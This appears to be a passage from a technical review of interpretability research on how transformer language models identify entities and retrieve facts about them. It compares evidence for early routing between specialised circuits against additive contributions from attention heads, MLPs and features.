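The natural interpretation is that an entity cell identifies Obama and later components find the fact. If activating one cell restores the answers about both his spouse and his birthplace, the cell evidently doesn't separate facts by relation. The evidence for this is limited, however, because the 109 questions covered 79 entities, and only 30 of those had two questions while the rest had one.

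The search also favours cells that ignore the relation. Its prompts put the attribute before the name, so the state at "Trump" could reflect whether the prompt mentioned his origin or his role. A neuron that responded only to "the origin of Trump" would vary across prompts and receive a low score. Yona and colleagues found relation-independent cells, which supports the first premise, but a model could also contain relation-dependent cells that their search would miss. They describe entity cells as gating access to distributed factual circuits, but they measured only the model's answers. They did not identify those circuits or check whether different cells activate different ones.

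The 200-entity list allows a rough comparison of people and places. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of 48 people (54%) and 56 of 82 places (68%) had cells that passed the suppression test, a gap that could easily arise by chance in samples this small. The cells for both groups were all in layers 0 to 5, at an average depth of 2.1 for people and 2.0 for places. So people and places do not seem to separate by depth at this stage, although different later components could still read their cells.

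Some entries suggest that the cells partly track the last word of a name. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a cell, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Helen of Troy shares a cell with the city of Troy, and that cell passed the suppression test for the city but not for Helen. A router that relied on it might send a question about Helen to the geographical circuit.

These results are also in some tension with *Fact Finding*, where different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. One explanation is that Pythia-2.8b spreads identification over many neurons while Qwen2.5-7B concentrates it, which would fit the weak results in other model families. The methods also differ. Google DeepMind replaced each neuron's activation with an average, and other neurons could have compensated, whereas Yona and colleagues picked the most consistent neuron and made a large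 change to its activation.

There is some reason to look for meaning in individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that encode steps such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by manipulating them. But these steps were encoded by sets of neurons rather than single ones, and a circuit that controlled subject-verb agreement contained about a hundred neurons.

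### Signals that an entity is known or unknown

The known-entity and unknown-entity features in *Do I Know This Entity?* track whether the model has facts about an entity, which is different from identifying it. An entity counted as known if Gemma 2 2B could give at least two of its attributes, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. The best features distinguished known from unknown entities whether they were basketball players, films, songs or cities.

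However, these features separated known from unknown entities best around layer 9 of the model's 26, which is a middle layer by the definition used here. Earlier features were less accurate and more specific to one type of entity. This is nearly the reverse of the routing claim, in which general identification comes first and specialised circuits follow. But the finding concerns only whether an entity is known, so other kinds of information could develop in a different order.

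The unknown-entity feature affects attention as well as refusals. Certain heads, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, move attributes from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to the state of a known entity reduced that attention, while adding the known-entity feature increased it. This is the closest that work on entity recognition comes to routing, because a signal about the entity changes how much later components contribute. As with the refusal result, artificially strong interventions may exaggerate what the feature does on ordinary prompts.

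In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which features influence one another and found that "can't answer" features are active by default when the model acts as an assistant. Features for familiar entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Manipulating the known-answer and unknown-answer features could make the model respond as though it knew something it did not. They suggest that the same mechanism explains an error that occurred without manipulation, in which the model recognised an author's name but named the wrong paper. Recognising the name had apparently turned off the default refusal, even though the model could not supply the correct answer.

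The same work gives little reason to think that the entity selects a single circuit once the model does answer. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway promoted "basketball" because of Jordan, and another promoted sports in general because of the word "sport". Both contributed at once, as additive combination predicts. Lindsey and colleagues report parallel pathways on almost every prompt they examined, though they chose their published examples from cases where the method worked.

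The signal for declining to answer also depends on more than the entity. A later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread (August 2025) reports that asking Claude to role-play as a child makes its "I don't know" features more active, even for a question it can normally answer.

In Gemma 2 2B, the same known-entity feature responds to a famous city and a famous basketball player, so it does not distinguish between them. Such a feature could help determine whether a model attempts an answer, but it could not determine whether the model uses a geographical or a biographical circuit.

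## Which facts about the entity are loaded before the question is read

Once a model has identified Marie Curie, it could process the question first and then look up only the relevant fact. Or it could immediately load her birthplace, occupation, nationality and spouse into the state at "Curie" and select one later. Researchers call the second process enrichment, and it happens mainly at the last token of the name.

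Enrichment is a problem for the routing claim if the model loads the same facts about Curie whatever the prompt asks. In that case, the early layers do not route between a circuit for birthplaces and a circuit for occupations, and the selection has to happen later. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, give a reason to expect the same facts to be loaded each time. When a name comes first, any question could follow it, so training favours a state that is useful for all of them. A weaker form of routing is still possible, in which the early layers detect that Curie is a person, and one circuit then loads facts about people while another loads facts about places.

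### Causal tracing and the editing objection

Much of the work on enrichment builds on causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues used. It takes three runs of the same prompt. In the first, the model processes "The capital of Canada is" normally. In the second, researchers add random noise to the token vector for "Canada", and the probability of "Ottawa" collapses. The third run has the same noise, but researchers restore one internal state to its value from the first run. They then compute

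indirect effect = P(Ottawa | noise, one state restored) − P(Ottawa | noise)

For example, if the noise cut the probability from 60% to 5% and restoring one state raised it to 35%, that state would have an indirect effect of 30 percentage points.

Meng and his co-authors found that restoring hidden states at the last token of the subject had large effects. They then repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs' outputs at their noisy values. Restoring an early-layer state no longer helped, but restoring a later one still did. So the early state matters because the MLPs process it, and that processing is complete by the later layers. In some cases an earlier token was decisive, such as "Madame" in "Madame de Montesson".

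*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar structure in GPT-J and a strong effect from attention in the earliest layers. It interprets the attention effect as the model piecing the name together, because a further test suggested that attention contributes little to recalling facts about the subject.

Causal tracing can't distinguish a signal that selects a circuit from the facts themselves, because adding noise to "Canada" destroys identity and category information together. Either could produce a large indirect effect.

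Causal tracing doesn't reliably show where a fact is stored. Researchers often check a traced location by editing the weights there to see whether the model's answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger. The best places to edit often differ from the ones tracing picks out. An edit in a middle layer that changes the model's answer from "Ottawa" to "Toronto" is therefore poor evidence that the layer belongs to a geography circuit.

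### How much the state at the name contains

Geva and colleagues measured how much information about a subject builds up at its name. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and included only facts that the model got right. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the subject and took the 50 highest-ranked words. They then calculated the share of these words that appeared in a list of roughly 1,100 uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. At layer 22 of GPT-J, for example, the top words for Joe Montana included "football", "NFL", "retired" and "quarterback". The average of a name's original token vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of this information.

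They then zeroed the MLP outputs at the name's last token for ten consecutive layers at a time. Removing the early MLPs cut GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%. Removing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

The attention heads that retrieve the answer depend on what earlier layers have loaded at the subject's name. Geva and her co-authors ran the model normally, but made later attention layers read the subject's state from an earlier stage, either the token vectors or layer 1, 5, 10 or 20. They counted how often the attention output at the end of the prompt ranked the model's eventual answer first. Using earlier states for the subject reduced this rate by up to 50%, while using earlier states for the other words reduced it less.

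However, the attributes rate is a loose measure because it counts related words, whether or not they are facts about the entity. GPT-2's top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok". In cases where attention retrieved the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens, when the lens was applied to the subject. The state contains a lot about the entity, but the fact needed to complete the prompt is usually not among its most prominent words.

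Some of these prompts put the relation before the name, so the model could have loaded the requested fact because of the question. A cleaner test uses the name without a question.

### Reading facts from a name alone

Google DeepMind probed Pythia-2.8b for the sports that athletes play. The probe was derived from an attention head in layer 16 that passes an athlete's sport to the end of the prompt, rather than trained. It was about 90% accurate by layer 6 of 32, and its accuracy levelled off at around layer 8. Accuracy fell slightly when the model received only the athlete's name, so Pythia-2.8b loads an athlete's sport even when the prompt hasn't mentioned sport. This is probably an easy case, because most athletes are known for their sport.

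Gurnee and Tegmark tested more entities and less obvious facts. They trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places and the year of death of 37,539 historical figures. Probes placed 60% of the way through Llama-2-7B explained 88% of the variation in coordinates and 79% of the variation in death years for names the probes were not trained on. In Llama-2-70B, the figures were 91% and 84%. Adding a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made little or no difference.

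For both kinds of fact, accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. If one circuit loads a place's location and another loads a person's dates, they seem to work over much the same range of layers.

A probe may get some of its accuracy on places by identifying the country and predicting its centre, which is simpler than recovering each place's coordinates. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a country out of the probe's training data, the error for its places in Llama-2-7B rose from 0.07 to 0.17, on a scale where chance is 0.5. Leaving out deaths from one century barely changed the error. They also found single neurons that track place or time and intervened on them, and they take the results as strong evidence that the model uses this information.

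### Relations that a linear map can recover

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how much work remains once the name's state is complete. For each relation, they approximated everything that the model does between that state and its answer with a single linear map plus an offset:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the state at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and o is the final state that produces the answer. The matrix W describes how small changes in s affect o, averaged over eight example subjects. The term b is a fixed offset, and β is a scaling factor. The researchers then applied the map to new subjects and measured how often its top word matched the model's, which they call faithfulness.

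Suppose the model's hidden state for Miles Davis yields "trumpet" when passed through a linear map for "plays the instrument" that was built from eight other musicians. The map is unlikely to contain much about Davis, so the hidden state must already have contained the information in a simple form. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. Maps that started from the original token vectors did much worse, so the layers in between must have added the information.

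The example prompts in this experiment made the relation clear before the name appeared, but the maps worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the name. Hernandez and his co-authors also inverted a map to find a change to Davis's state that would make the model answer "guitar". Edits like this produced the intended answer about 81% of the time on average, so the model uses the information the maps extract.

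The model had often loaded the correct fact even when the context led it to give a wrong answer. In one test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer to only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Yet the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

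But the method worked poorly for many relations. No linear map exceeded 6% faithfulness for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. The method tended to do worst on relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez et al. suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode the right one linearly in a single layer.

### Which facts are ready before the question

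Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer a different explanation. They suspected that the method works when a fact is salient, meaning that the entity's name readily evokes it. They took the state at the name in layer 17 of OLMo-3-7B, about halfway through the model, and used the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" to estimate which words the model would likely produce from that state. They made this estimate without the specific question, then checked how highly it ranked the model's eventual answer to that question.

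The rankings predicted which relations a linear map could recover. The correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations and ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 in seven models. The table shows some of the results for OLMo-3-7B, with ranks converted from the logarithms that Rohweder et al. report.

| Relation | Kind of fact | Typical rank of the answer before the question | Faithfulness of the linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
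| Country's capital | geographical | 7 | 88% |
| Landmark's country | geographical | 49 | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | geographical | 17,000 | 54% |
| Person's native language | biographical | 49 | 92% |
| Person's occupation | biographical | 550 | 71% |
| Person's university | biographical | 24,000 | 59% |
| Person's father | biographical | 5,100 | 7% |
| Person's mother | biographical | 15,000 | 7% |

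A person's native language is about as easy to recover as a country's capital, while a company's headquarters and a person's university are both far down the ranking, so these results don't divide into geographical and biographical facts. If early layers load facts selectively, they seem to load what an entity is known for, whatever the category of fact.

The figure for capitals is uncertain because it comes from fewer than ten test countries. The university score is inflated because the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. The low scores for parents do not prove that the model fails to load their names, because the linear map may be partly responsible. It performed even worse on fathers than the rankings would predict, probably because there are hundreds of possible names.

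The model may also load facts about the wrong entity when a surname shared with something more famous outweighs the first name. For Rolf Thommessen, listed in the data as an actor, the highest-ranked token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing.

Rohweder and his co-authors also split each linear map into an offset that is the same for every subject and a part that depends on the subject. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals produced the correct answer for 12 of them. When the researchers kept its offset but took the subject-dependent part from the map for largest cities, the combined map still produced 12 correct capitals. The offset alone produced none. So in this approximation, both questions use much the same information about the country, and the offset determines which city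 the map produces.

That looks more like addition than routing. However, the two questions are very similar, and the parts were not fully interchangeable. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8, and using the subject-dependent part from a question about currencies reduced the number of correct capitals to 6.

The loading also depends partly on the prompt, as the Cristiano Ronaldo example showed. When Niwa and colleagues stopped the name's tokens from attending to the year in relatively early layers, the model's predictions got worse. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the year worsened predictions when done in later layers.

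### How many layers one fact needs

Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient set of layers, and their results show how a model loads individual facts. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model completes with "German".

First, they looked for the layer where processing at the name is finished. They "locked" the state at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer by copying it into every higher layer at the same position, so that it could no longer change. The necessary processing ended at the earliest layer where the model still answered "German" after locking, which was layer 9 in their example.

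Next, they isolated subsets of the layers below that point. They ran Merkel's original token vectors through only the layers in the subset, in order. In the skipped layers, they inserted states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

They built each subset by repeatedly making the largest jump that worked. In the Merkel example, jumping from the token vectors to layer 5 made the model answer "English", while jumping to layer 4 preserved "German". From layer 4, the largest jump that worked was to layer 8. They continued until locking the latest state gave the right answer. They then repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the original end point, to see whether a different set of layers could also give the right answer.

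They ran this on 2,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, a standard set of factual statements:

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where processing at the name is sufficient | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the token vectors as a step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
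| Average end point of the alternative paths | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |
| Primary paths where the full name could be decoded | 12.9% | 9.1% |

On average, the model finishes the necessary work at the name within the first quarter of its layers. This is some evidence against the claim that early layers only identify the entity and middle layers supply the facts, but it is limited because locking freezes only the state at the name. Later positions still pass through every layer, and their MLPs could use the entity's identity to look up the fact. Agarwal likewise found that information about the entity is available at its own token from the earliest layers but determines the answer only much later.

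The final state at the name is often not enough by itself either. Hochman and her co-authors gave the higher layers the finished Merkel state but replaced the states below it with those for Bill Gates. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. Later positions evidently also use the entity's states from lower layers, so the model does not load everything into one vector and read it once.

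The decoding result is harder to interpret. For names of several tokens, the researchers inserted states from each path into a prompt designed to make the model write out the entity's name. The model rarely wrote the right name, although the same paths were enough to produce the right attribute. A model may be able to retrieve a fact without first forming a clear representation of the entity's identity, which would undermine the first step of the routing claim. Or the prompt may fail to detect many representations of identity. This seems at least as likely, because other methods recover identity from early layers much more often.

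Differences between relations were inconsistent. A broad relation, such as a landmass's continent, sometimes needed fewer layers than a specific one, such as an organisation's headquarters. But the order of difficulty changed between the two models, and between the primary and alternative paths of the same model. Different relations used somewhat different sets of layers, but even the clearest contrast, between continents and headquarters, is between two kinds of geographical fact.

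Most of the prompts put the relation first, so "mother tongue" could already have influenced the state at "Merkel". In the few prompts that put the name first, processing ended at later layers in Llama but not in Qwen. The main results therefore show how many layers a fact needs, but not whether the model would have loaded it without the question.

### What redundancy means for separate circuits

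The alternative paths make it hard to think of a circuit as one fixed set of layers. For 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, Hochman and her co-authors could join the start of one path to the end of another and still get the right answer. Their search was not exhaustive, so there are probably more paths than they found.

Even if a model can still name capitals after researchers ablate a few layers, those layers may normally help it recall geographical facts. Redundancy may also help explain the editing objection. Hochman and her co-authors suggest that an edit can work by interfering with a necessary step, wherever the model stores the fact.

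Redundancy still does not rule out specialised circuits. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so facts about places and people could pass through the same layers while using different neurons. And because Bill Gates and Merkel are both people, this method would not detect a category signal that activated a circuit for people, a limitation it shares with patching between Canada and France.

### Whether attention or MLPs do the early work

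Most of the evidence that MLPs load facts comes from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated the main experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. In causal tracing, early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, early attention had very large effects, concentrated in a single layer.

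A second test gave the opposite result. The researchers restored a clean state at the subject, but blocked either attention or the MLP by holding it at its noisy value in the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, blocking attention reduced the benefit of restoration by 8%, while blocking the MLP reduced it by 84%. In a third test, they zeroed each component's output over five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Here, removing early attention did cause a large drop in that count in the Qwen-based models.

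Choe and her co-authors trust the third test more, because information can get around a blocked attention layer. They conclude that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention. But the results also fit a simpler account, in which attention brings together the information that identifies the subject and the MLPs then load the facts. Restoring attention's output would restore the subject's identity, and removing it would deprive the MLPs of the information they need to load the facts. A restored clean state already contains the information attention gathered, so blocking attention should then have little effect.

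The pattern persisted when every subject was a single token, with no fragments to combine, which counts against this account. This control isn't decisive, because an attention head can attend to its own position and copy information about the token there, so restoring the head's output could still bring back the subject's identity.

The difference between model families is not consistent either. Removing early attention also did the most damage in Llama-3.2-3B, and a larger Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared MLP width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern.

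The Qwen results can be reconciled with those of Yona and colleagues, who found that single early MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B could control recall of facts about an entity. If attention gathers the parts of a name and an MLP neuron responds to the result, disrupting either step would impair recall. Nobody has tested both steps on the same prompts. Choe and colleagues also averaged over all kinds of fact, so their results don't show whether facts about places and facts about people depend on early attention to different degrees.

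## How the relation in the prompt selects the answer

If the model's internal state at "Marie Curie" already holds her birthplace, occupation and nationality, the model has to use the words "was born in" to select one of them. There is fairly good evidence that models register the relation early, as the routing claim requires. But most experiments on how models select the answer suggest that many components contribute regardless of the question, and that the relation shifts their combined output towards the right answer.

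### How the question reaches the end of the prompt

Geva and colleagues traced the relation by blocking attention from the last position to either the subject's tokens or all the other tokens, which express the relation. They blocked it in nine consecutive layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

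Blocking the relation words reduced the probability by 35% to 45% at the most sensitive depth, and blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%. The subject's effect peaked in the middle and upper layers, and the relation's effect peaked earlier. A second method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each state contributes to the answer, gave similar results. The relation words were relevant only in the first few layers, while the subject's tokens stayed relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the model (roughly layer 32 in GPT-2 and layer 19 in GPT-J).

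The order of the two peaks is more reliable than the size of the relation's effect, because both models rely heavily on the first token of a prompt. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the relation words caused a drop of about 20% when the block included the first token and less than 5% when it didn't. Blocking can also miss information that moved to another position in an earlier layer.

Relation words such as "capital of" need very little processing and are nearly ready for use after a single layer. When Geva and her co-authors made GPT-2's later attention layers read the original token vectors of the words outside the subject, attention retrieved the answer on only about 5% of prompts. When those layers read the states from layer 1 instead, attention retrieved the answer on 59% of prompts, not far below the normal 68%.

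This supports the second premise of the routing claim. The relation is available early at the words that express it, but in Agarwal's experiments on Llama-3-8B the last position did not reliably carry it until layer 10 of 32, just inside the middle layers. A router in the early layers would therefore have to read the relation at those words, or at a name that follows them, rather than at the end of the prompt.

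### How attention heads retrieve the attribute

To test whether attention heads then extract the requested attribute, Geva and her co-authors applied the unembedding matrix to each attention layer's output at the last position and checked whether the top word was the model's eventual answer. The two matched in at least one layer for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J. The same test on the MLPs gave 31% and 41%, so most of the extraction happens in the attention layers, but some happens in the MLPs.

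Retrieval depends on both the subject and the relation in the prompt. In GPT-2, attention's success rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the last position was blocked from attending to the subject, and to 31.5% when it was blocked from attending to the relation words.

Some heads also appear to store facts in their parameters. For 30% of the successful retrievals in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and her co-authors found a head whose weights directly link one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. A single head can hold hundreds of links, sometimes for different kinds of facts. One in layer 31 links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Berlin".

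None of this explains how "was born in" leads the heads to retrieve "Warsaw" rather than "physicist". The relation might control which heads attend to Curie's name. That would be a late form of routing. Alternatively, every head might contribute regardless of the question, as it would under addition. Researchers have to examine individual heads to distinguish these possibilities.

### Four mechanisms that add up

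Chughtai and colleagues did this for Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts that covered ten relations, such as "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". They split each head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit into a part that comes from the subject's tokens and a part that comes from the relation words. They averaged each part over all the prompts for one relation and compared them:

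R = average contribution from the subject / average contribution from the relation words

They call a head with R above 10 a subject head, one with R below 1/10 a relation head, and the rest mixed heads. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but they also found all three types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

**Subject heads** attend to the name and output attributes of that entity. One in layer 16 outputs "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Another, in layer 18, matters for prompts that ask where someone is a professor. When the researchers fixed its attention on the name, it output "Cambridge" for Stephen Hawking and "Chicago" for Michael Jordan. Jordan was never a professor, but he played for the Chicago Bulls.

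**Relation heads** attend to words such as "country of" and raise the scores of many possible answers, largely regardless of the entity. Chughtai et al. checked this by copying the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. On average, this did not make the model less likely to give the right answer.

Relation head 31 in layer 13 is important for both sports and countries, so it does not belong to a circuit for one category of fact. On a broader set of 10,000 prompts, it mostly promoted words for places and positions. The researchers suggest that it promotes sports because a sport's name can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium".

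**Mixed heads** draw on both the subject and the relation. For the Colosseum's country, a head in layer 23 added 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the Colosseum's tokens and 0.30 from the relation words.

MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many candidate answers without favouring the right one. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output ranked Niger first and Burkina Faso second.

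The subject heads provide the best evidence for addition over routing. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still contributes substantially to "basketball". The specialised basketball head in layer 22 also attends to Jordan's name about equally whatever relation the prompt contains. If the model routed questions, its basketball pathway should be inactive on a prompt about Jordan's country.

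The model's rankings also contain traces of this. For a prompt about where Stephen Hawking was a professor, the honour "CBE" ranked 31st and "cosmology" 47th among some 50,000 tokens. Both are associated with Hawking, but neither is a university, so the question doesn't explain why they ranked so high.

Chughtai and his co-authors estimate that subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, leaving out several components that suppress it. They also removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured how much the model's loss on the right answer increased:

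| Relation | Kind of fact | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | geographical | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Landmark's country | geographical | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Person's country | biographical | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |
| Athlete's sport | biographical | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
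| Professor's university | biographical | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |

All four groups matter for both kinds of fact. The balance varies a lot from one relation to another, though each row covers only 7 to 15 subjects. The variation does not match the division between geographical and biographical facts.

Chughtai and his co-authors suggest that retrieving Jordan's sport does little harm when the prompt is about his country. The softmax turns a moderate lead in logits into a large lead in probability, so the model can give some support to wrong answers and still answer correctly if all the circuits support the right one. Adding up several shallow circuits may also be easier to learn than building a longer one that first selects what to retrieve.

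### What the additive account leaves open

These results count against strict routing in Pythia-2.8b, but they don't rule out every form of routing. The few late-layer heads that attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city are one exception.

In the larger Pythia-6.9b, however, a relation head in layer 26 promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation words. When the researchers stopped the relation words from attending to the name, the head promoted much the same sports for every athlete. So an earlier head had apparently copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport", where the relation head read them. This mixes the two sources of information before the final sum, but it is still not routing, because the relation head receives facts about the athlete, not a signal that switches it on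 or off. The researchers expect larger models to contain more sophisticated circuits.

A more serious gap comes from the method, direct logit attribution. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue in *InversionView* that it is unsuitable for components that affect the output through later ones, as an early router would. Chughtai and his co-authors could therefore show that off-topic heads keep contributing, but they could have missed an early signal that adjusts how much those heads contribute.

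### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A later study of a much larger model found a similar division of labour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To do this, they approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons.

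Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activated a group of features that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activated features that promote "Austin". A shortcut that did not depend on the Texas features also contributed to the answer.

The researchers then pushed groups of features in Claude itself to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

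They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

The "say a capital" features do much the same job as the relation heads and MLPs in Pythia. The model seems to retrieve Texas regardless of the question, since the Texas features stay active when the researchers suppress "capital". This fits the additive account better than routing.

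It is less clear how the two paths combine. The features for "Austin" might add up support from Texas and from "say a capital", or they might activate only when both are present. Weakening either input can't distinguish these possibilities, because it would reduce the features' activation in both cases. Swapping Texas for California can't either, because it only replaces one state with another, just as patching between Canada and France only replaces one country with another.

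Lindsey and colleagues also kept the model's attention patterns fixed when they traced the features. If the word "capital" caused a head to attend to "Dallas", their graph would include what the head copied but not why it attended there. This omission matters for routing because attention is one of the most likely places for a model to select between sources.

### Early neurons that activate later ones

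*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) may describe the nearest thing to routing in ordinary transformers. It distinguishes value neurons, which directly raise the score of the answer, from query neurons, which help activate the value neurons. Individual dimensions inside an attention head also count as neurons. The paper studies GPT2-large (36 layers) and Llama-7B (32 layers) on questions whose answers are languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months.

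To find value neurons, they calculated how much each neuron's output v raises the log probability of the right word w when it joins the existing state h:

value score = log P(w | h + v) − log P(w | h)

To find query neurons, they used the key-value formula for MLPs. An earlier neuron that writes the vector u pushes a later neuron with key k towards activation in proportion to

query score = u · k

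The highest-scoring value neurons were in the deep layers. For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the top 200 value neurons in attention and the top 100 in the MLPs. This reduced the probability of the right answer by 99.6% in Llama-7B and 99.2% in GPT2-large, while zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.14%.

Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallower MLPs reduced the probability of the right answer by 95% on average in both models, compared with about 1% for random neurons. In Llama-7B, the drop was 93% for capitals and 98% for countries. The researchers describe a chain in which MLP neurons in the shallow and middle layers activate value neurons in attention, which then activate value neurons in the deep MLPs.

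Routing would require a chain like this, but ordinary fact retrieval could also produce one. Yu and Ananiadou searched for query neurons at every position in the prompt, including the subject's, so many of the neurons they removed may have been loading facts about France at the word "France". Without those facts, later neurons would have nothing to match, and the model would no longer produce the answer. Removing random neurons is a weak control for this, because most neurons do little on any given prompt. A better control would be to remove neurons that are equally active on the same prompt but have low query scores.

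Another result is evidence against a shared router. Yu and Ananiadou counted the neurons that ranked among the top 300 query neurons on more than half of the sentences for one type of answer. If a common signal for capitals activated the circuit for capitals, the same early neurons should recur across countries. In Llama-7B, only one neuron recurred for capitals, one for countries and one for languages, though 44 did for months. GPT2-large had 51 recurring query neurons for capitals and 26 for countries, so a shared signal is more plausible in that model.

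Even the Llama result does not exclude a shared signal. A model can spread a signal over many neurons and use different ones for each country, so that their combined output points in the same direction every time while hardly any individual neuron recurs. The counts also can't show whether questions about people and questions about places use different query neurons, because the researchers sorted their questions by type of answer and did not test a distinctly biographical relation.

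### Different wordings activate different neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, make a more explicit case for selection. They asked whether a model uses the same neurons for a fact however the prompt words it. Using three existing methods, they identified the MLP neurons most responsible for the answer to each of several paraphrases, then calculated a consistency score:

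consistency = neurons that appear for more than one wording / all neurons that appear for any wording

If three wordings of a fact yield the neurons {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g, h}, only one of the eight neurons, a, appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. In Llama-3-8B, all three methods classified 77% of facts as inconsistent, and the average score for such facts was about 0.03. The share was 42% in GPT-2 and 55% in Llama-2-7B. The methods for locating neurons are imperfect, but it's unlikely that all three misclassified the same facts by chance.

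Erasing facts had effects that fit these scores. When the researchers zeroed the weights of the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama-3-8B, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording but only 0.04 on others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. To erase inconsistent facts across wordings, they had to zero the neurons for every wording, which roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

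Chen and his co-authors then reduced the strongest attention scores on a prompt. The neurons they had identified for that wording became less active, and the model's answer became less likely. Neurons for other wordings of the same fact and randomly chosen neurons changed little. The researchers conclude that attention selects which neurons express a fact.

"Selects" may be too strong a word. Attention supplies the MLPs with information from the rest of the prompt, so weakening attention would remove the pattern that a neuron's key matches. Lookup by matching would therefore produce this result without a separate switch. To show that a switch exists, the researchers would have to leave that information in place and change only the signal that supposedly chooses between neurons.

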